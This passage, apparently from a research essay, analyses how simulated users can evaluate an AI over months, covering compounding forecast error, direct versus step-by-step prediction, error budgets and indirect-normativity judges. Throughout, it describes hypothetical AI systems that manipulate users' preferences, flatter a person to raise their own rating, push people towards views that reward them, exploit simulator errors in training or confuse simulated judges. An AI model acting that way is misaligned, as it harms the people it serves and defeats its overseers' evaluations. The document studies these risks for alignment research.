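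Duan and colleagues compared the timing of simulated events with real data from Foursquare, an app that records visits to places. Their simulation matched the real gaps between events and number of events per month more closely when it had information about time and place. Timing is weak evidence of what people thought or said. Language models and three annotators rated the plausibility of the conversations, mostly above 90 out of 100. Removing the memory step lowered the models' score for staying in character from 96 to 86, but the annotators' score only from 95.3 to 94.4.

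Neither Duan and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues checked whether their simulated people developed as particular real people did over months. Duan and colleagues avoided real long-term chat logs to protect privacy. Cheng and colleagues compared simulated people with real office workers, but only over a few days each. All of Cheng and colleagues' simulators kept a daily plan and a memory of earlier activities, but the ones that also used statistics from people's real days still varied too little from day to day.

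A record can also preserve a mistake. If the simulator wrongly records that the woman cycles to work, the entry may influence her replies for the rest of the 90 days. If the simulator had only a long transcript to draw on, the same remark might eventually lose its influence. A record helps most when researchers can check its entries against the real person.

### When there is nobody to observe

Correcting the simulation is easier when researchers want to know what the woman will think after talking with the AI, because they can keep asking her. If they want to know what she would have thought without the AI's influence, there is no such version of her to ask.

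Resetting the simulation to the real woman's ratings instead brings in the AI's influence, so the more often researchers do it, the less harmful the AI appears. Suppose she ends at 48 but would have ended at 43 without the AI, and that this 5-point effect builds up evenly and none of it fades. If researchers reset the no-AI simulation to her real rating on day 45, they will find an effect of only 2.5 points, even if the simulator is otherwise perfect. If they reset it every morning, they will find about 0.06 points, one day's worth.

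They could subtract the AI's influence from her rating before each reset, but they would need to know how large it was, which is what they are trying to find out. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a model used to evaluate a system is useful evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that system. A simulation that takes in the woman's current opinions is no longer independent of the AI that helped form them.

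Researchers can safely add new information to both simulations if the AI didn't influence it. For example, bus fares would have doubled on day 31 even without the AI, so researchers can add that to both. They can also add facts that were already true on day 0, such as her brother's delivery firm. But if she joins a campaign for the charge on day 50, they can't add that to the no-AI simulation, because the AI may have led her to join.

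Researchers can also randomly assign a thousand people to use the AI and another thousand to go without it. The second group's average is then roughly what the first group's would have been without the AI. They can use this average to correct the average of many simulations, but not to determine where this woman would have ended up.

She could also stop using the AI for a while. If a tenth of its influence on her rating faded each night, about 4% would remain after 30 days, and her rating would be close to what it would have been without the AI. But if differences in her opinion fade that quickly, the simulator's earlier errors will probably fade too, so the simulation needs little correction. If L is 1, neither the errors nor the AI's influence fades, so a month's break would not bring back the opinion she would otherwise have had.

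## Is it better to skip the turns and predict the end?

Someone who only needs the woman's rating on day 90 can predict it directly from her state on day 0, in a single step, instead of simulating 1,800 turns. Even the simplest direct forecast, that she will still say 40, is closer to her actual rating than the simulator's 62.

Let δ_K be the largest error a direct predictor can make K turns ahead. None of its predictions becomes the input to another, so errors can't build up that way. A rollout's error has the limit derived earlier from the carry-over factor, so direct prediction has the better guarantee when

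δ_K < ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K − 1))

With the earlier bias of 0.05 points a turn and K at 1,800, the right-hand side is 5 points if L is 0.99, 42 if L is 0.999 and 90 if L is 1. A direct predictor that might be off by 10 points has a better guarantee than turn-by-turn simulation in the last two cases but not the first.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Beyond Myopic World Models* and point out that direct prediction replaces one difficulty with another. The relation between day 0 and day 90 is harder to learn than the relation between one turn and the next, so δ_K may grow with K. Learning it also requires examples that span 90 days, and the woman's record contains only one, compared with 1,800 examples of a single turn.

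### When the AI reacts to the person

A direct predictor of a robot's position takes the starting position and the full list of actions as input. In a conversation, nobody can list the AI's answers in advance, because they depend on what the woman writes.

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a partial solution. The model has a separate function for each number of steps ahead, so one predicts the state after one step, another the state after two, and so on. Every function starts from the real starting state. The program uses each intermediate prediction only to choose the next action, then adds that action to the sequence and predicts again from the starting state. In tests on three standard control tasks with predictions up to eight steps ahead, agents that used this model did as well as or better than agents that used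 a one-step model.

Each prediction about the woman would start from what she really said on day 0. But an error in one prediction could still affect later ones through the AI's answers, because its answer on turn 301 depends on the state predicted for turn 300 and becomes an input to every later prediction. The method would also need 1,800 functions, or a single model that takes the horizon as an input.

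### A hundred steps in one jump

Li and colleagues built such a model. It compresses a list of actions of any length into one set of numbers, combines this with the starting state, and outputs the final state. They trained it to predict up to 100 steps ahead and tested it on four simulated bodies. They compared it with ADM, which had learned to predict at most three steps ahead, and MoSim, the one-step model from the earlier comparison of world models.

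The table gives the mean squared error for a running cheetah whose actions came mostly from an expert controller.

| Steps ahead | Direct model | ADM | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 25.6 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 34.1 | diverged |

The direct model wasn't always more accurate than MoSim. When the cheetah's actions were random, MoSim had the lower error at 200 steps (0.32 against 0.51). For a hopping robot with random actions, MoSim's error one step ahead was 0.01, compared with 0.37 for the direct model.

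Most of the advantage came from the training objective, which is the more useful finding for user simulation. ADM processes the actions one at a time and carries an internal state along, so it doesn't skip the steps. Li and colleagues retrained it to predict up to 100 steps ahead and tested it on a walking humanoid. Its error at 100 steps, on a standardised scale, fell from 0.78 to 0.30, close to the direct model's 0.27, but its error at one step rose from 0.14 to 0.34.

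One-step training gives every step the same weight, but some steps affect the end result more than others. If L is 0.99, about 5% of a mistake made 300 turns before day 90 remains on that day, while if L is 1.01, the mistake grows to about 20 times its original size. Training on the final state weights each mistake by its effect on that state.

So a simulator that writes out every turn might also improve if its training rewarded the right ending. There is some evidence that this works in conversation from Chen and colleagues' customer-service simulator, which they rewarded for both the outcome and the path to it.

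Long training horizons were necessary, though. Models trained on horizons of at most 50 steps did well up to 50 and then got sharply worse, while those trained on up to 100 stayed accurate at 200. If the same is true of predicting people, a forecaster who has followed users for one month can't assume that the same model will work for three months.

These simulated worlds are also deterministic, so the same start and actions always produce the same end. The woman's life could turn out differently even from the same start and actions. If she were equally likely to finish at 30 or at 70, a model trained to minimise squared error would predict 50, which would never be her final result. A direct forecast for a person should therefore be a range or a full distribution.

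### Worlds made of text

In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested direct prediction on three simulated worlds that programs interact with through text. ScienceWorld is a set of school science tasks, Jericho is a collection of text adventure games, and CEO-Bench is a simulated company that reports its figures every week.

Text games are closer to conversation than a simulated running cheetah is. The program has access to only part of the state, and a fact from much earlier can suddenly matter. The errors are also similar. A text model puts the player in the wrong room, much as a simulator might put the woman on a bicycle, whereas a robot's predicted leg position may be only slightly off.

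Wang and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the result of a series of planned actions. The recursive version is an ordinary rollout. The direct version reads all the actions and predicts only the end. The structured version also reads all the actions at once, but it writes a short list of what each one changes, and ordinary code applies those changes to the starting state. This version avoids starting new predictions from its own predicted state, but an early mistake can still influence later ones because it writes the changes one after another in a single text.

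All versions used the same 4-billion-parameter language model, but some worked from the raw history and others from a written summary of the current state. The scores below run from 0 to 100. For the company, they measure how close four predicted figures were to the true ones, and for ScienceWorld, they measure how many facts were right.

| Version | Company, 1 week | Company, 10 weeks | ScienceWorld, 1 step | ScienceWorld, 10 steps |
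|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, raw history | 92.5 | 70.3 | 94.5 | 73.7 |
| Direct, raw history | 89.0 | 74.8 | 97.0 | 79.6 |
| Recursive, written state | 92.2 | 72.2 | 93.3 | 85.4 |
| Direct, written state | 92.3 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 87.8 |
| Structured, written state | 93.8 | 81.7 | 96.4 | 89.4 |

In both worlds, the direct versions beat the recursive ones at ten steps. When predicting the game score in Jericho from the raw history, the direct version had a larger average error than the recursive one ten steps ahead (2.3 points against 1.9) but a smaller one 20 steps ahead (3.1 against 4.7). A forecast that nothing would change scored 90 for the company one week ahead and 59 ten weeks ahead, so it is only good where things change slowly.

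Avoiding recursion explains only part of the structured version's lead. On the company task, averaged over horizons, it scored 5.6 points higher than the recursive version that used a written state. When both were trained the same way, it led by 3.1 points. The rest of the lead came from extra rewards during training, including one for correct intermediate states.

### Following a made-up fact

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each model's score fell when they inserted a false statement into the written state, saying that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. The recursive version's score fell by 11.1 points on average over horizons of one to ten weeks. The structured version's fell by 5.4 points after its first stage of training and by 1.7 after all its training. An irrelevant false statement made almost no difference to any model's score.

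The figures for one week ahead suggest that this isn't a direct measurement of compounding. At that distance the recursive version has made only one prediction and fed nothing back, so feedback can't explain why it lost 8.0 points while the fully trained structured version lost 3.0. After that, the recursive version's loss moved between 8 and 14 points without rising steadily, while the structured version's loss shrank to 0.1 by week ten.

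A small loss is also not always a good sign, because a model that discounted every new fact would do very well in this test. If the company really had been losing $5,000 a week, the forecast for week ten should have changed a lot. In the woman's case, we want a forecaster to ignore a false claim that she cycles to work, but to update when she really does buy a bicycle.

Another of their tests checked whether the models' predictions reflected the actions taken. Starting from the same history, a company pursued aggressive growth, cut costs or followed a control plan. Each model predicted the result of one plan, and the researchers measured whether the prediction was closer to that plan's real result than to the other plans' results. Only the fully trained structured model did better than a forecasting program that had no information about which plan the company followed, and the margin was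 small. The recursive and direct versions that worked from the raw history did worse.

A direct forecast can be accurate on average while ignoring the AI altogether. The forecast would then be the same for every AI, so it couldn't show how different AIs affect people differently.

These worlds still differ greatly from a conversation. The models received the future actions in advance and predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead. Researchers can also generate as many companies as they like (165 for training here), and each one follows fixed rules.

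### Economic forecasts point the other way

Economists have faced the same choice for decades. To forecast unemployment two years ahead, they can predict next month and repeat the step 24 times, or fit a separate model that predicts month 24 directly. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. Each forecast used only data from before its starting date.

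The step-by-step forecasts were usually more accurate, and their advantage grew with the horizon, which is the opposite of what one would expect from compounding error alone. The two methods were nearly equal at three months. At 24 months, the mean squared error of the direct forecasts was 5% to 10% higher on average, depending on how the researchers chose the number of past months to include.

The explanation is a trade-off between bias and the error from having little data. Repeating the one-month model compounds any systematic error in it, and a direct model can avoid that. But 44 years of data contain more than 500 one-month steps and only 22 separate two-year periods, so the one-month model's estimates are more precise. For most series, this mattered more than the bias.

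Prices, wages and money were the exception. When the models used only the last four months, direct forecasts of these series a year ahead had a mean squared error 13% lower than step-by-step forecasts. When the models used 12 months, the advantage disappeared. These series seem to depend on more than four months of history, and giving the step-by-step model more history worked as well as skipping the steps. *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and simulations. Step-by-step forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better when the model is wrong.

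*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* proves this for linear systems. When the model's input includes the whole state, repeating a one-step model gives the lowest error as data accumulate. A one-step model trained on multi-step results comes next, and a direct model comes last. When the input includes only part of the state, some error remains even with unlimited data, and the direct model has the least of it while the repeated one-step model has the most. The same pattern appeared in a test on one nonlinear system.

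In one example from that work, a system has a long-run carry-over factor of 0.9, but a one-step model given only a noisy part of the state learns a factor of 0.99. After 20 steps, the model would predict that 82% of a difference remains, when the long-run factor leaves only 12%. A user simulator could similarly overestimate how long the effect of an argument lasts because it has no access to what else is on the woman's mind. However, the models in the theorem use only the latest observation, and a language model that reads the whole transcript may recover some of the hidden information.

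Much of a person's state is hidden, which favours direct prediction, but records spanning 90 days are scarce, which favours simulating the steps.

### Asking a language model for the result

A language model might make up for the scarcity of records because it has already learned a great deal about people. Researchers have tested this on experiments in which participants see a message and answer questions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative Americans in 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

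That is far better than the correlations of about 0.4 for individuals after a single conversation, but average effects on groups are easier to predict. *The AI interviewer* describes another project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. It recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted effect sizes. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, such as an argument about buses that persuades people who ride them and annoys people who drive. Forecasting one woman's rating depends heavily on predicting interactions correctly.

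Training on real responses improves a model's predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Training brought the model's predictions for unseen studies 36% closer to the real distribution of answers. A similar collection of 90-day records would be much harder to assemble.

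### From the day-0 interview to day 90

To forecast the woman's rating directly, researchers could interview her on day 0, add a summary of how the AI behaves, and feed both to a model trained on other people's results. As an invented example, suppose the data from a thousand people gave this rule:

rating on day 90 = 6 + 0.85 × (rating on day 0) + 3 if the AI tends to favour the charge

For her, the prediction is 6 + 34 + 3 = 43, 5 points below her real rating of 48. A better model would use more of the interview, but extra detail can also make predictions less accurate. With a thousand people and ordinary regression, 10 useless predictors raise the expected squared error by about 1%, while 500 roughly double it.

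The summary has to describe the AI, not the woman's own 90 days with it. Mentioning that the AI discussed traffic on 200 turns would partly reveal that she kept bringing traffic up, which is a form of the look-ahead bias described earlier.

The training data would have to come from people followed for the full 90 days, including as many as possible of those who stopped using the AI. These people would need to have used comparable AIs, preferably assigned at random, because people who choose a more opinionated AI may differ from those who don't. If changes over 90 days vary between people about as much as they did after one conversation (a standard deviation of 22 points), researchers would need about 15,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two AIs.

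Adding more people doesn't make up for having too few AIs. If two AIs differ in how often they mention politics, how warm they are and how long their answers run, nobody could tell from the final ratings which of those differences mattered, even with a million users of each.

A direct forecast for a very different AI would be little more than a guess. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) examined models that predict people's behaviour from written descriptions of experimental tasks. Under new experimental conditions, some predictions were wildly wrong and even reversed the real relationship, and the standard checks did not reveal these errors. Rollouts are also less reliable with unfamiliar AIs, but they include the new AI's actual answers, while a direct forecast uses only the features someone chose to put in the summary.

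Direct prediction also doesn't show why the woman's answer would change. A forecast of 43 could reflect a good argument about buses, flattery from the AI, or her getting tired of disagreeing. Running a simulation alongside it doesn't solve this. If the simulated woman ends at 62, her transcript explains a rise to 62, not the forecast of 43. Separate forecasts for days 30, 60 and 90 would show roughly when her answer changed, but as Li and colleagues note of their own model, separate predictions aren't guaranteed to form one believable path.

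Researchers can also choose a number of steps between one and 1,800. Marcellino and colleagues mention that a forecaster can repeatedly apply a model that predicts several periods at a time. If a thousand people rated the road charge every week, researchers would have about 13,000 examples of a one-week change, and a 90-day forecast would take only 13 steps. A bias of 1 point a week would add up to 13 points if none of the error faded. If L were 0.99 a turn, about three-quarters of any gap would disappear each week, and the error would level off at 1.3 points. Answering every week might itself affect people's opinions of the charge, so some participants should answer only on day 0 and day 90.

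## Can an AI be judged by what a simulated person would conclude after months?

An AI trained to please people may serve them better, or it may make them easier to please. Suppose that on day 90 the woman also rates the statement "This AI has been good for me" at 85. If the AI spent three months flattering her and lowering her expectations, that rating is poor evidence that it did her any good.

One proposed remedy is to have the AI scored by someone it never influenced. A simulator models the woman living through the 90 days without the AI. This simulated woman then looks at how things went for the real woman and rates the AI from 0 to 100. The AI can't win her over by manipulating the real woman. She should probably see what happened but not the conversations, because 1,800 turns of persuasive text might persuade her too.

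### Where the idea comes from

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines an AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would decide after thinking for a very long time, far more than 90 days, in a virtual world with powerful resources. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI can act on its best estimate of the result. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing how to find it. Christiano thought his version was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

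*Indirect decision theory* uses the same idea to define a possible world's value as how good the author would judge it to be after ideal reflection. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky proposes that a very advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew what it knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood themselves perfectly.

Other researchers have applied the idea to systems that recommend videos or articles, using a simulated judge whose preferences change in the ordinary way, without deliberation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how users' choices and preferences would change under a new recommender. They scored the items users chose by the users' preferences at the time,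 by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items. A recommender that shifts people's tastes can do well on the first score but will tend to do badly on the other two.

Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count. One of them is close to the proposal for the woman:

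score = Σ Σ P(θ_t = θ | no AI) × R_θ(turn t), summed over turns t and possible views θ

Here θ is everything that affects her judgment, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood, and R_θ is how she would rate the events of a turn given θ. The formula weights each rating by the probability that she would have had that θ on that turn without the AI.

The table applies all eight answers to the woman. The middle column covers only what the judgment itself requires.

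| Whose judgment counts | What someone has to simulate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each turn, as she sees it then | Nothing | Rewards changing her early so that later turns please her |
| Hers on day 90, applied to the whole period | Nothing | Ignores objections she had before the AI changed her |
| Hers on day 0 | Her day-0 opinion of later events | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
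| Hers as it would have developed without the AI | 90 days without the AI | Gives up on the AI improving her views, and may still reward influence |
| Hers on each turn, if the AI leaves the development of her views unchanged | 90 days with and without the AI | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| Her immediate reaction to each answer | Nothing | Misses later harm |
| A view that the designers consider correct | A long deliberation, if that is how they choose it | Someone has to decide what counts as correct |
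| Every view she could come to hold | Results with and without the AI, judged from each view | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

So only proposals like Christiano's and Yudkowsky's need a long simulated deliberation. The three that refer to life without the AI need a long simulation of ordinary life, and several need no long simulation. Carroll and colleagues assumed that everyone's preferences, and how they change, were fully known, so even a perfect simulator would not fix these weaknesses.

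An AI can still have reason to manipulate someone when it is scored by a judge it can't influence, because the judge may approve of the results. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. An AI scored by his original view does best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even once he hates it.

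Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe three ways to estimate how someone's preferences would have developed. Designers can simulate the person under a default policy, apply a simple rule for how such preferences usually change, or freeze the preferences at their starting value. In a simulated recommendation system, all three reduced drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the full simulation slightly ahead. If people change little anyway, freezing their preferences may therefore be a good substitute for a long simulation, and it takes less computation. But preferences still drifted under all three methods. Users in this system came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences.

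The method also requires that the estimate not depend on the AI's actions, even indirectly. This rules out correcting the estimate with the real woman's ratings, because the AI may have influenced them.

### The error budget

Suppose researchers simulate N people and average their verdicts. Each simulated verdict differs from the true one by a shared bias, b, plus an individual error with standard deviation s. If the individual errors are independent, the typical error of the average is

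√(b² + s²/N)

Suppose b is 5 points and s is 20. The earlier bias of 0.05 points a turn levelled off at 5 points when L was 0.99, and an error of about 20 points remained for one person after a forecast from a single conversation. Nobody has measured b or s for a 90-day verdict.

| Simulated people | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.04 |
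| 1,000,000 | 5.00 |

With 16 simulated people, the two sources of error are equal. Adding more people after that barely helps, and a 1-point effect is far too small to detect in an average that is typically off by 5 points.

Real people vary too, but a random sample of them has no simulator bias. If real verdicts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 25 randomly chosen people is typically within 5 points of the true average, which on these figures is as accurate as the average of a million simulated people.

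### When subtraction removes the bias

Researchers usually want to compare two AIs, or an AI with no AI. With biases b_A and b_B and N people in each group, the typical error of the difference is

√[(b_A − b_B)² + 2s²/N]

With a thousand people in each group, the second part contributes about 0.9 points, and researchers can reduce it by simulating more people. The first part disappears only if the bias is the same in both groups.

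Some kinds of simulator bias could plausibly be the same for different AIs. A simulator might give too many high ratings whatever the AI does. If two versions of an AI differ only in how they format recipes, the simulator would probably make the same errors with both when the conversation doesn't involve recipes.

A tendency to give in too easily is different, because its effect depends on how often the AI argues. Suppose each argument moves the simulated woman 0.1 points too far. If AI A makes 40 arguments and AI B makes 10, the biases are 4 points and 1 point, and the comparison is off by 3 points. If the second group has no AI, its results don't contain this bias, so none of it cancels.

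The two biases can even have opposite signs. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. If one estimate is 5 points too high and the other is 5 points too low, the difference between them is off by 10 points.

The two biases must be highly correlated for subtraction to remove most of the error. Suppose each bias is typically 5 points and their correlation over many such comparisons is ρ. The typical error left after subtraction is 5√(2(1 − ρ)) points. This is 5 points when ρ is 0.5, so subtracting gains nothing, and 2.2 points when ρ is 0.9. Reducing it to half a point requires a ρ of 0.995.

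All the users in the 2022 recommender study were simulated, so the true scores were known. Over ten steps, a recommender trained only for engagement earned a true total of 6.33 on the three scores, and one trained on all three earned 16.05. Carroll and colleagues then estimated the same totals with the model they had learned from user records, which gave 8.91 and 14.87. The order was right, but the estimated gap was 6.0 points instead of 9.7. The estimate was too high for the recommender that shifted people's preferences and too low for the one that mostly didn't, so the error in the gap was larger than the error in either total.

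### What each use requires

To rank two AIs, a simulation only has to get their order right, so it can tolerate more error when their true scores are further apart. If the error in the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the simulation will correctly rank two AIs that are 10 points apart 98% of the time. This falls to 84% at 5 points apart and 58% at 1 point, which is little better than chance.

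Results from short tasks fit this pattern. *GAUGE* (2026) reports that simulated users and a language-model judge ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as an objective measure of success, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But they couldn't reliably rank agents that performed about equally well, and decisions about which version to release often depend on such comparisons. Satisfaction with a conversation had little to do with whether the agent completed the task, so a simulator could predict people's satisfaction perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether an AI had helped them. Zhou and colleagues likewise consider simulated users useful for broad comparisons, but call for separate tests with people before anyone makes claims about real users.

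**Detecting a large average effect.** As a rough rule, an effect has to be about twice the remaining error before we can be confident that it isn't zero. With 5 points of error, a simulation could show that an AI shifts opinions by 15 points on average. It could not detect the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, which would be just under 1 point on the woman's scale and would require an error of less than half a point to detect. A simulation with 5 points of error can still help identify very manipulative AIs, but failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that an AI is safe.

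A forecast of one person's verdict can't be averaged over many people, so its typical error is √(5² + 20²), or 20.6 points. If the forecast is 60, the chance that the woman's real verdict would be above 50 is only about 69%. That is too uncertain to decide whether this AI has been good for her, and part of the uncertainty would remain even with a perfect simulator.

When the simulated person's conclusion is used as a training reward, a constant bias does no harm, but training will exploit errors that depend on what the AI does. The simulator therefore has to be accurate about any unusual behaviour the AI might discover, including behaviour that no test covered, and the average error over typical conversations doesn't measure this.

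A verdict on day 90 also provides very little information about any one of 1,800 answers. Suppose choosing one answer over another on day 12 raises the day-90 verdict by a tenth of a point, and that verdict varies by 20 points from run to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 630,000 complete simulations with each answer, or more than a billion turns for each. They could need far fewer if training pools evidence from many similar answers or pairs of runs share some of their random draws, but neither method removes the bias.

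### Many short judgments

Developers could have the judge look only a little way ahead instead of 90 days. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants. In training, a simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questioned the assistant about three products and decided whether to buy one. The customer gave one version of the assistant feedback straight away, but gave the other feedback only after finding out whether the purchase met the requirement.

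Two hundred people then tried the two assistants. Immediately after the conversation, they gave the version trained on immediate feedback an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 and the other version 3.69. Once buyers learned whether they had got what they needed, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed about the same, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

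This is good evidence that a simulated verdict can improve how an AI treats real people. But the simulator had to supply only one fact about each purchase, which is far easier than simulating three months of a person's life. Liang and colleagues note that longer processes with several stages would need a more adaptive form of simulation.

They also argue that errors in the simulated outcomes give an AI no reason to mislead anyone, because the outcome of a purchase doesn't depend on what the AI told the customer. The AI still influences which product the customer buys, though, so it could learn to steer people towards products whose outcomes the simulator overrates.

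Researchers can check short judgments against real people within minutes or days, but these judgments miss slow effects. An AI that moves the woman 0.1 points a day will move her 9 points by day 90, and a daily judge is unlikely to notice. Biases in the daily scores don't compound as they would in a rollout, but they still add up. If each score is 0.1 points too high, the total after 90 days is 9 points too high.

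Planning less far ahead can make manipulation less or more rewarding for an AI. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI loses 100 points by turning a man into a conspiracy theorist, then gains 100 points on every later step, so manipulating him produces a net gain only over three steps or more. In another, clickbait gains more points immediately but destroys the user's trust, so it is the better choice only for an AI that considers just the first step.

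### A chain of judges

A chain of judges is a compromise between short judgments and a long one. The woman as she is on day 0 judges the first day. A simulation then carries her forward by one day, and the day-0 version checks that she still trusts the result. The new version judges the second day and approves the third day's judge. The chain continues to day 90 in one-day steps, each short enough to test.

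But if each judge accepts a successor within half a point of her own view, the last judge can be 45 points from the first without anyone objecting. If each link has a 1% chance of going badly wrong and later judges can't repair the error, only 40% of 90-day chains will avoid such an error. The arithmetic is the same as for a rollout, with 90 steps instead of 1,800. If each judge removed a tenth of the drift she inherited, the half-point errors would level off at 5 points, but the chain would need some independent way of knowing which direction led back to the first judge's view.

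Comparing every judge with the day-0 woman would stop the drift, but it would also stop her from changing her mind for good reasons. Asking the real woman to approve each judge doesn't work either, because the AI has been talking to her. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with regularly retraining an AI on a person's current preferences, which is that someone the AI has already changed may simply endorse the change.

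### Abstaining when simulations disagree

Researchers can simulate the same woman with several language models and abstain from using the verdict unless the results agree. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes simulating one user with several models, but it compares the results with the real conversation to improve the user's description, not to decide when to abstain. Yudkowsky's goal for the AI includes a kind of abstention, since the AI would act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree.

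As in the earlier example of 100 simulators, models that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the 5-point bias has a 3-point component common to all language models and a 4-point component specific to each one (3² + 4² = 5²). Averaging five models reduces the typical bias to √(3² + 4²/5), or about 3.5 points. Averaging more models can't bring it below 3 points.

Abstention also makes the judge least useful where people most need one. The simulations will probably all conclude that the AI shouldn't lie about bus times, but differ on whether it should have encouraged the woman to leave her job. The strictest rule in the table, which requires the AI to be better than no AI according to every view she could come to hold, often permits nothing.

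Training also requires a score for abstentions. If an abstention scores 0 and a bad verdict scores −10, an AI that would otherwise get a bad verdict does better by confusing the simulators. If both score −10, the AI will learn to avoid every subject on which simulations disagree.

### Real people who stay away from the AI

Developers could recruit a thousand real people who agree not to use the AI for 90 days, instead of using a simulator. At the end, they would learn what the AI did for its users and rate it. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would have a typical sampling error of 0.8 points, compared with 5.04 for a thousand simulated people.

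Trials of about this length are feasible. Mitchell and colleagues list controlled studies of people using chatbots that lasted from 3 to 12 weeks. But each verdict takes three months, and developers may have replaced the AI by then. Volunteers drop out, and those willing to avoid an AI may differ from those who use it. Friends who use the AI can also pass on its arguments to volunteers who are avoiding it. A panel also can't show what this woman would have concluded, because she isn't on it.

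A panel this slow can't score every answer during training, but researchers could use it to measure the simulator's bias, b. If they simulated the same thousand people and compared the simulated verdicts with the real ones, they could estimate b to within about 0.6 points. They could then subtract b from later results, as long as each new AI caused the same bias.

### Would the deliberation end in the same place anyway?

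Defenders of long simulated deliberation can fairly reply that the worst bounds depend on assuming that mistakes persist, and that someone who keeps thinking can reach the same conclusion by many routes. The woman may come to the same view even if she hears the argument about buses on day 12 instead of day 52, or misremembers a figure and later looks it up. A longer simulation could then be more accurate than a short one, which is why it makes sense for Christiano's judge to have so much time.

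This works only if differences between two versions of her thinking fade, which requires L to be below 1 over most of the deliberation. The effects of early mistakes and accidents of timing then fade too, but those of a bias that recurs on every turn persist. Even when L is 0.99, such a bias can account for the whole 5-point shared bias in the error budget.

The simulation also has to converge on the person's conclusion rather than the language model's. In the experiments described earlier, models often settled on conclusions of their own, so simulations that start from different opinions and end in the same place may only be showing the model's view. Agreement between different models would be somewhat better evidence, but they share some errors and could agree for that reason.

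There must also be only one view she could settle on, or at least no boundary between outcomes near her path. Suppose careful thought would take her to 35 if she was below 50 after the first month, and to 70 if she was above it. A one-point error that put the simulated woman on the wrong side of 50 would then grow to 35 points, and further thought would only settle her more firmly in the wrong view.

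These conditions seem more likely to hold for some questions than for others. Evidence from other cities can correct mistaken beliefs about whether a road charge would reduce traffic, so people who keep investigating have a reason to converge. But the question of how much cleaner air is worth compared with her brother's business may not have an answer that evidence can establish. Two equally careful versions of her could disagree about it indefinitely, depending on whom they talked to first.

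She also isn't deliberating during ninety days of conversation about recipes, work and occasionally traffic. She may hardly think about the charge, and her answer on day 90 may depend on her bus ride that morning. The argument for convergence is much stronger for Christiano's judge, who has the time and resources to examine every consideration. But no real person has ever completed such a deliberation, so researchers have nothing to compare the simulated verdict with.
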